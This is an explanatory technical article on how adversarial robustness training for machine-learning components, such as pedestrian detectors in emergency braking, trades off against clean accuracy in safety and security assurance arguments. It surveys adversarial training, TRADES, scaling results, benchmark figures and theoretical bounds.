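# Clean accuracy against adversarial robustness in combined safety and security arguments

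## What do the safety claim and the security claim each say?

A machine-learning component in a car, a robot or a medical device can fail on ordinary inputs or on inputs that an attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the component gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attacker makes the worst change possible within stated limits. Training that raises robust accuracy usually lowers clean accuracy.

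In an automatic emergency brake, for example, a camera films the road, a trained detector picks out pedestrians in the image, and the car brakes if one of them is on a collision course. The maker has to support a safety claim, that the detector seldom misses a pedestrian in ordinary driving, and a security claim, that it still finds enough of them when someone has tampered with what the camera sees. The maker has two candidate detectors. Model A is an ordinary model trained for clean accuracy alone, and Model B is a robust model trained to resist attack. The figures in the table are fictional and only illustrate the conflict.

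| | Model A (ordinary) | Model B (robust) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed in ordinary use | 1% | 3% | at most 2% |
| Pedestrians missed under the stated attack | 90% | 40% | at most 50% |

Model A meets the safety requirement but fails the security requirement, and Model B does the opposite. Out of 1,000 pedestrians in ordinary use, A misses 10 and B misses 30. Out of 1,000 under attack, A misses 900 and B misses 400. The table's lower row counts only pedestrians covered by an attack, so it does not give the frequency of attacks. A detector draws a rectangle, called a detection box, around each object it finds, and a pedestrian is missed if no box overlaps them. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses the same test to decide whether an attack on a pedestrian detector has succeeded, on the grounds that a car would drive straight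 into a pedestrian who has no box.

Real detectors show the same pattern, though less consistently. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that hardened detectors lose accuracy on clean images, and cites an earlier result in which mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, dropped by 12%. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), an older hardened detector called MTD performs fairly well under attack but much worse than the ordinary detector on clean images. The paper's new detector roughly matches the ordinary one on clean images, so the loss at least varies between designs.

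### Clean error and robust error

Clean error is whatever clean accuracy leaves over. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define it for a model that sorts inputs into two classes. Written for any number of classes, the clean error of a model $f$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{clean}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}.$$

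Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so its average $\mathbb{E}$ is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. Clean error averaged only over images that contain a pedestrian is the miss rate in the upper row of the table.

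Robust error puts an attacker between the input and the model:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbf{1}\{\text{there is an } x'\in B(x,\varepsilon) \text{ with } f(x')\neq y\}.$$

The set $B(x,\varepsilon)$ contains every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. An image now counts as an error if the model misclassifies any input in that set. For images, researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any pixel. A budget of 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255 then lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 steps.

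An unaltered image belongs to its own neighbourhood, so every ordinary mistake is also a robust mistake. Robust error is therefore never lower than clean error, and the two are equal when $\varepsilon$ is 0. Zhang and colleagues call the difference boundary error, the share of inputs that the model gets right without any alteration but that lie close enough to its decision boundary (the surface where its answer flips) for an allowed change to move them across. If the attacked pedestrians in the example are otherwise ordinary, A's 90% consists of 1 point of clean error and 89 points of boundary error, and B's 40% consists of 3 points of clean error and 37 points of boundary error. Moving from A to B removes 52 points of boundary error and adds 2 points of clean error.

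These numbers are meaningful only with a threat model, which states what the attacker can know, reach and change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the brake, the threat model could specify an attacker who wants a pedestrian to go undetected, can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, and knows the detector completely. Security researchers call an attack with complete knowledge white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume full knowledge because, as in cryptography, a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They concede that small pixel changes are a poor match for real threats, but argue that they are still worth studying because a model that fails against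 them will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that the definition treats an undefended model the same as one that only a few of the allowed changes to each input can break. According to *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), the usual formula makes clean and robust accuracy harder to reconcile. The paper instead compares the model's output with the true label probabilities at the altered input rather than at the original one. For a security claim, the first objection matters most when the attacker gets only a few blind tries, because an attacker with time to search needs to find only one change that works.

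### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, $\theta$, to make a loss $L$ small on average over the training inputs. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the correct one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder target:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

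The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the threat model allows. The inner maximisation is an attack, which holds the model fixed and looks for the allowed change to the image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation trains the model by looking for parameters that keep the loss small even on images altered by this attack.

In practice the two steps alternate. The attack step is usually projected gradient descent. The program starts from a random point inside the allowed set, calculates which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, moves every pixel slightly in that direction, pulls the image back if it has left the set, and repeats. The training step then uses the altered image with its correct label, so that the detector learns to report a pedestrian despite the adversarial pattern.

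This objective includes the unaltered image only as one of the many allowed changes, the one with $\delta=0$, and gives it no separate term. A parameter setting that gets a few more ordinary images right but makes the worst case slightly worse therefore scores worse overall. This is one way the method can reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists lower accuracy on clean data as a usual effect of the method.

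The inner search is also approximate. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that the search gets close to the worst change any gradient-based attack would find, but they acknowledge that a much worse isolated point could still exist.

### Claims, evidence and hazards

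An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated claims. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one type, the safety case, which supports a claim about the safety of one system in one operating context. For example, the claim might be that a detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians on country roads in daylight, and the evidence might be a test result. The argument must then explain why the test images represent those roads and why a 2% miss rate in the detector makes the whole braking system acceptably safe. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. Each goal splits into smaller goals until every branch ends in evidence, and contexts and assumptions are attached to the tree. A security assurance case has the same form and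 supports the claim that a system is acceptably secure. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) studies how companies can build one.

Safety claims start from hazards, the states of a system that can lead to harm. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the detector in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator. It identifies two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, the risk of a death is high, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there, which the paper calls ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The requirements allow the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and its false positives per image may not exceed 0.1% within 80 metres.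 The fictional brake tracks only missed pedestrians, not ghost braking.

A permitted miss rate of several per cent usually applies to single camera frames. A car sees the same object in many frames, so missing it in one does not necessarily mean missing it altogether. Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a stop-sign detector that must be correct in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They derive such figures from the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the rest of the system needs before it acts. Requirements are also hard to word precisely. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, point out that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian is. The detector learns the concept from images labelled by people who are not entirely consistent with one another or with themselves.

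SMIRK's safety case deliberately makes no security claim. Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. They also rate security as a low priority among the system's qualities. Conversely, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of scope. A team working from either document alone would therefore fill in only one row of the table above.

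Inconsistent use of the word "robust" makes this worse. When Paterson and colleagues require a detector to be robust, they mean that it must cope with rain, fog, glare, poor light and half-hidden signs. Zhang and colleagues use robustness to mean resistance to changes that an attacker chooses. Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that the field still lacks a formal definition. A safety team can therefore truthfully report that its robustness tests went well without having run any attacks. Natural degradation, such as noise, blur or fog, is called corruption, while robust error and robust accuracy refer only to performance under attack.

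### Average case and worst case

In ordinary driving, nobody chooses images to make the detector fail. A combination of low sun and a patterned coat may defeat it, but the harm is proportional to how often that combination occurs. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accounts for this frequency in his definition of "acceptably safe". The system must fulfil its guarantees for a set share of the inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions about the operating domain, with each input weighted by its probability. For the fictional brake, that share is at least 98%.

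The weighting no longer applies when there is an attacker. If a change within the budget defeats the detector and the attacker can find it, its rarity in nature offers no protection. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any failure, so they would probably not distinguish this system from one that never fails. A capable attacker may still find the failure, because an attacker does not search at random.

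The two claims therefore need different evidence. An average can be estimated by sampling. With 10,000 independent test pedestrians, a measured miss rate of 1% has a standard error of about a tenth of a percentage point, and testing more pedestrians reduces it further. But a larger sample doesn't correct for a test set that fails to resemble the road, and Burton states that nobody ever knows the exact distribution of inputs for a system as complex as automated driving. Model A's true miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than 1%.

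Apart from sampling error, Model B's measured robust error of 40% can only be too low, because any attack that a tester runs may overlook the worst change. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, showed how far the measured error can fall below the true error. PixelDefend, a defence with a robust accuracy of 75% under the original kind of test, fell below 10% when they attacked it with a stronger search, and a denoising defence for larger images went from 75% to 0%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its 47%. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, but can only gather failed attempts. Model B passes its security requirement by ten points, and that margin has to cover any additional error from attacks within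 the threat model that the testers did not think of.

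## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points in 2017. The most robust model on RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, now trails ordinary models by 2 to 6 points on CIFAR-10, depending on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The gap is 4 to 12 points on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual perturbation budget, the most an attack may change each pixel's brightness, is 8/255 of the full range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

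In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in two ways and measured its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, which was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% when they attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. A safety requirement usually limits errors, so the ratio of clean error rates is more informative for the safety claim than the drop in accuracy. Adversarial training raised clean error from 4.8% to 12.7%, a factor of more than two and a half.

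### TRADES and its weight β

The objective that Mądry and colleagues used offers no direct way to say how much clean accuracy one is willing to give up. Zhang and colleagues added such a control in a training method called TRADES. It follows their split of robust error into clean error and boundary error, with one term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

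Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second compares the model's outputs on the original image and an altered copy, and it is large when a small alteration can change the output a lot. Minimising it pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. $\beta$ is the weight on the second term (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$, and later papers use $\beta$).

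In each training step, the program first searches for the altered image. It starts by adding a small amount of random noise to the original, because without noise the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. It then takes ten small steps that increase the difference between the two outputs, and finally adjusts the parameters to reduce both terms. Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training. If $\beta$ is very large, the first term has little effect, and training favors a model that gives every image the same answer, because such a model has no boundary error.

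Between these extremes, each value of $\beta$ gives a different operating point. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the curve with a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 0.031 (practically 8/255) and a 20-step attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

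Each point of robust accuracy requires a larger loss of clean accuracy further along the curve. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. The last step, from 3 to 5, is a poor trade-off by almost any standard, since it lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only about 1.

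With a larger network and $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, while the same network with ordinary training reached 95.3% clean accuracy. This drop of more than 10 points was larger than in 2017, but the network was also considerably more robust. With $\beta=1$, the larger network scored 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, better on both measures than the model of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 87.3% and 47.0% under the same attack.

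The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same range of $\beta$ lowered clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%, at a budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues say this is probably because the digits are easier to classify.

### More data and larger models

The usual explanation for why the robust model makes more mistakes on clean images is that adversarial training produces a more complicated decision boundary, which generalises worse to unseen images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) summarises this explanation, then disputes part of it. If this explanation is right, more training images should help, and they do.

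TRADES can be trained largely on unlabelled images, because its second term uses no labels and another model can predict the labels that its first term needs. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar photographs from a much larger collection, and then trained a robust model on both sets. This model had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest of several attacks, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the earlier TRADES model under the same attacks. No change of $\beta$ had raised both accuracies at once.

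The same experiment includes a rare like-for-like comparison. An ordinary model also trained on the extra photographs reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. With equal data, robustness reduced clean accuracy by 6.7 points.

In a further test on house-number photographs, with a budget of 4/255, robust training on 73,000 labelled images gave 94.7% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding 531,000 images without labels raised this to 97.1% and 86.0%, and restoring their labels added only 0.4 points to each. Extra data has diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 extra photographs gave about half the benefit of 500,000. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, and they expect more data to help only as long as the images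 resemble CIFAR-10.

Suitable photographs eventually run out, so researchers began generating pictures. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained one on CIFAR-10's training images, used it to generate 50 million new pictures of the ten classes, and mixed these with the originals at a ratio of four to one. Their largest network reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. The previous best without outside photographs was 88.74% and 66.11%, using 100 million pictures from an older generator. Generation adds no new photographs, so the gain must come from making better use of the same 50,000 training images. Wang and colleagues report that the generated pictures stopped the network from overfitting to the attacks used in training.

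A larger network also helps, raising robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. With 50 million generated images, a smaller network in the same study reached 92.27% clean accuracy and 67.17% robust accuracy, about 1 point and 3.5 points below the larger one, which also trained somewhat longer. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found that a very small network trained against a strong attack assigned every image to one class, although ordinary training could make it an accurate classifier.

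### The scaling study and its human raters

How far can scale go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality and fitted a formula to the results. For a perfect image generator it reads

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

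where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $a$, $b$ and $E$ are constants fitted to the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The constant $E$ remains however large both become, and poorer generated images raise both $B$ and $E$. The loss on the left mixes clean and attacked performance, with the TRADES weight fixed at 5.

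According to the formula, the 2023 model of Wang and colleagues was too large for its amount of training. A network with under a third of the parameters and the same amount of computing had slightly higher robust accuracy, at 71.59%, and 93.11% clean accuracy. With more computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. That is 3 points more robust accuracy than the 2023 model, but only 0.4 points more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, scaling up was by then strengthening the security claim far more than the safety claim.

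Extrapolated to unlimited size and perfect generated images, the formula gives a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%. Matching the human raters described below would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The largest training run in the study used a little over $10^{21}$, so this projection extends eight or nine orders of magnitude beyond the data. The direction of the trend is credible, but the exact maximum is too uncertain to rely on.

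To find out why a ceiling exists, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that had fooled their best model. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer contained a recognisable object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like another class, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

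This is suggestive evidence from a small study. All three people belonged to the research team, and the original images were small and blurry. The attack targeted the network rather than the people, so the 90% figure does not measure how well humans would resist an attack aimed at them. Still, the evidence is hard to dismiss when people confidently call a picture of a horse something else.

Removing the invalid images raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. That correction is reasonable for a benchmark, since a classifier shouldn't have to identify an animal that is no longer visible in the image. It would be a mistake for an emergency braking system, because the pedestrian is still on the road whatever the tampered image shows, and the security claim has to include the miss. Preliminary results in the same study indicate that the attacks used in training also create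 invalid images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches the network a label that the image no longer supports, which may also affect clean accuracy.

### The best current figures

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones, because papers on robust models seldom report how an ordinary model would have scored. RobustBench tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Its most robust entries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training.

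| Model | Dataset, ε | Attack | Clean | Robust | Ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20-step gradient attack | 87.3% | 45.8% | 95.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 20-step gradient attack | 84.9% | 56.6% | 95.3% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | strongest of several | 89.7% | 62.5% | 96.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.3% | 70.7% | not reported |
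| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.7% | 73.7% | not reported |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.3% | 96.0% typical, 99.5% best |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 78.8% | 62.1% | 83.1% typical, 91.0% best |

"Typical" is the median accuracy of ordinary models whose architectures match or are closely related to those of the robust models in that dataset's ranking, and "best" is the highest published accuracy of any ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the MeanSparse model's clean error of 6.4% is 1.6 times the typical error of 4.0%, but almost 13 times the best error of 0.5%. A team that could have used the best ordinary model should measure the loss of safety against that model, because it is the one they would be giving up.

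Neither comparison isolates the effect of robustness on accuracy. The best ordinary models were often trained on huge external datasets, which can inflate the gap. Bunzel tried to exclude those models, but the top figures did not change, which suggests that the leaderboard's labels do not reliably identify them. The typical figures probably understate the gap, because the leading robust models on CIFAR-10 were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images that their ordinary counterparts never had, and for ImageNet Bunzel chose baselines from an older training recipe even where an improved one existed.

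Robust models lose an average of 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. These averages cover all robust models whose exact architecture has a published accuracy under ordinary training. CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, so the loss seems to grow when models have to make finer distinctions.

Individual models vary widely around these averages. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of RobustBench's ImageNet models on a common sample of 1,000 images. Three of them have a clean accuracy of about 75%, but robust accuracies under AutoAttack of 38.8%, 47.0% and 53.6%. The least robust of the three is from 2022, and a 2024 model with the same architecture does better on both measures, with 79.1% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy. Low clean and robust accuracy may therefore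 reflect a weak model rather than a trade-off between the two. Every robust accuracy figure should also name the attack used, because a 100-step gradient attack left robust accuracy 2 to 6 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did in the same measurements.

Researchers still treat the loss of clean accuracy as an unsolved problem. For example, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an obstacle to real use and proposes another training objective to reduce it.

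### The price of a guarantee

All these robust accuracies count inputs on which the attacks tried were unsuccessful, whereas certified robustness requires a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given input. Carmon and colleagues obtained such proofs by randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change up to a certain length can alter the answer. Estimating the margin left a 0.1% chance of error and took 10,000 noisy copies per image, which is a lot of computation for a system that must react in real time.

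The theorem measures the length of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each by at most 2/255 gives a length of at most $\sqrt{3072}\times 2/255\approx 0.435$. A guarantee for that length therefore covers a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

Even at this small budget, certified networks in 2019 had clean accuracy 16 to 32 points below that of an ordinary model. With the extra photographs, the smoothed classifier had 80.7% clean accuracy and 63.8% certified accuracy, while the ordinary model trained on the same data had 96.4% clean accuracy. Other certified networks, trained without those photographs, did worse: one had 70.2% clean and 50.0% certified accuracy, and an ensemble of networks had 64.1% and 63.6%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023)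 has since applied training on generated images to certified networks, using a training mix that was 70% generated.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A maker of emergency braking systems cannot take its expected loss of clean accuracy directly from the table. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and each shows one main object, while a road camera records large frames with distant and half-hidden people. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, but most of a road scene contains no pedestrian. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a pedestrian and braking for an obstacle that isn't there have different consequences. Average accuracy can also hide large losses in individual classes.

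The budgets cover only small changes, which may affect every pixel. They exclude stickers and printed patches, which change a few pixels a lot. Even among the changes they cover, the loss of clean accuracy depends on how the limit is defined. RobustBench's second CIFAR-10 ranking limits the overall length of the change (its L2 norm) to 0.5, which Bunzel considers a weaker threat. The average loss there, compared with a standard model of the same architecture, is 4.0 points, about half the loss in the first ranking.

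RobustBench ranks only image classifiers, but the brake needs a detector. Published losses in clean accuracy for hardened detectors range from considerable to almost none, so measuring the loss for a particular brake requires training a standard and a hardened version of its detector on the same road images and counting the pedestrians each one misses.

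## Why do some proofs say the two must conflict?

Measured losses of clean accuracy range from almost nothing to more than ten points, so they don't show whether a better training method would remove the loss altogether. Several proofs show that for some kinds of data no method can. In some, an attacker can reverse the features that make a model accurate. In others, inputs of different classes lie so close together that an attack can turn one into the other, or the training set is too small to learn a robust model. All of these proofs concern artificial data defined by a formula, so they apply to a real component only if its data share the property that causes the conflict.

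### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised a classification task in which the conflict is easy to calculate. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model has to predict it from $d+1$ numbers, the features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

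The strong feature $x_1$ agrees with the label with probability $p$. Each of the $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. In the emergency brake, the strong feature might be a human outline, which is occasionally hidden or misleading, and the weak features might be thousands of faint regularities in the pixels.

If $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features leaves the mean at 0.03 times the label but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The average is therefore centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

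Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=0.06$. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average is then centered three standard deviations below zero, and its accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

| Model uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.06 |
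|---|---|---|
| Average of the 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

The attack succeeds because all the changes are in the same direction. If each weak feature moved by 0.06 up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel and shift the average by only about 0.0006. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the general rule for models that add up weighted features: an attacker can shift the total by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can be large even when every weight is tiny.

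Tsipras and colleagues proved, for a standard type of linear classifier and a slightly larger $\eta$, that ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both. After the worst allowed change, a weak feature points away from the correct label on average, so any weight on it does harm, and adversarial training removes that weight. The best available defence therefore loses almost five points of clean accuracy even when the training works as it should.

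### The bound for every classifier

A cleverer model might combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues ruled this out for any classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

Let $e_r$ be the model's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and $e_w$ its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is $p\,e_r+(1-p)\,e_w$. The attacker reverses all the weak features. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct strong feature then looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. The model cannot tell them apart, and their labels are opposite, so it is right on the attacked inputs exactly as often as it is wrong on the clean ones. Its accuracy under this attack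 is therefore $p\,e_w+(1-p)\,e_r$, a weighted average of its two clean error rates.

With $p=0.95$ and a permitted clean error of $\delta=0.01$, the model gains most by making all its errors on inputs whose strong feature is wrong. These are 5% of all inputs, so $e_w$ can be at most 20%, and robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. Other values follow in the same way:

| Clean accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
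|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The model that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit in the last row.

If the fictional brake's limits of 2% and 50% were error rates in the artificial task with $p=0.95$, no model could meet both, because a model with 98% clean accuracy can have at most 38% robust accuracy. With $p=0.962$ that maximum would rise to 50%, and with $p=0.98$ the strong feature alone would meet both requirements. Whether the two claims conflict can thus depend on a difference of one to three percentage points in the reliability of the features that an attacker cannot reverse.

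The bound holds for unlimited training data and models of any size. But it depends on the assumptions that the strong feature is the only robust information, that its errors are irreducible, and that the attacker can reverse everything else. Zhao therefore words the result as a statement that such distributions exist. In the 2019 conference version of their paper, Tsipras and colleagues claim that there is an inherent tension between the two goals, but in the preprint's abstract they claim only that there may be one.

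Before relying on the bound, an engineer would have to establish how well the attack-resistant features together predict the label, and show that the remaining clean accuracy comes from features the attacker can reverse. For linear classifiers, Tsipras and colleagues suggest comparing each feature's average correlation with the label to $\varepsilon$. A feature whose correlation is below $\varepsilon$ does not help a robust model. They tried this on handwritten fives and sevens from MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Ordinary training on a few strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training, and adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

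This is good evidence that the mechanism occurs in real images, though only for a linear model and two digits. A pedestrian detector computes its features in many layers, so nobody can check them pixel by pixel. Instead, one can train the best robust detector possible and use its clean accuracy as an estimate of $p$. That estimate could be too low but not too high, since a better training method might find robust features that this one missed. It can therefore show that two requirements are compatible, but not that they conflict.

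### Classes that overlap

Inputs that lie close together can also create a conflict, whatever features a model uses. Suppose an image of a pedestrian in dark clothes and an image of a tree trunk differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ in any pixel and are equally common. Any model that labels both correctly has 100% clean accuracy on the pair but 0% robust accuracy, because an attacker can turn each image into the other. A model that answers "pedestrian" for both images and everything within $\varepsilon$ of them gets one of the two right with or without an attack, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 50%.

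If the images are between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. Any label the model gives there is wrong for one of the images, so robust accuracy again cannot exceed 50%. But the model can still label both unaltered images correctly, so this kind of overlap limits the security claim without weakening the safety claim.

The same is true of two classes that scatter normally around opposite centres $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ with standard deviation 1 in every direction. If the attacker can move an input by a total length $\rho$, the lowest possible robust error is

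$$\Phi\big(-(\lVert\mu\rVert-\rho)\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This is a special case of a formula in Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, which credits the result to earlier work. For $\lVert\mu\rVert=3$, the lowest error is 0.1% without an attack, 2.3% for $\rho=1$ and 15.9% for $\rho=2$. It reaches 50% at $\rho=3$, when the attacker can cancel the whole difference between the classes. Up to that point the best decision boundary is always the plane halfway between the centres, so the most robust model is also the most accurate one. A team that fails its security requirement here would gain nothing by accepting more clean errors.

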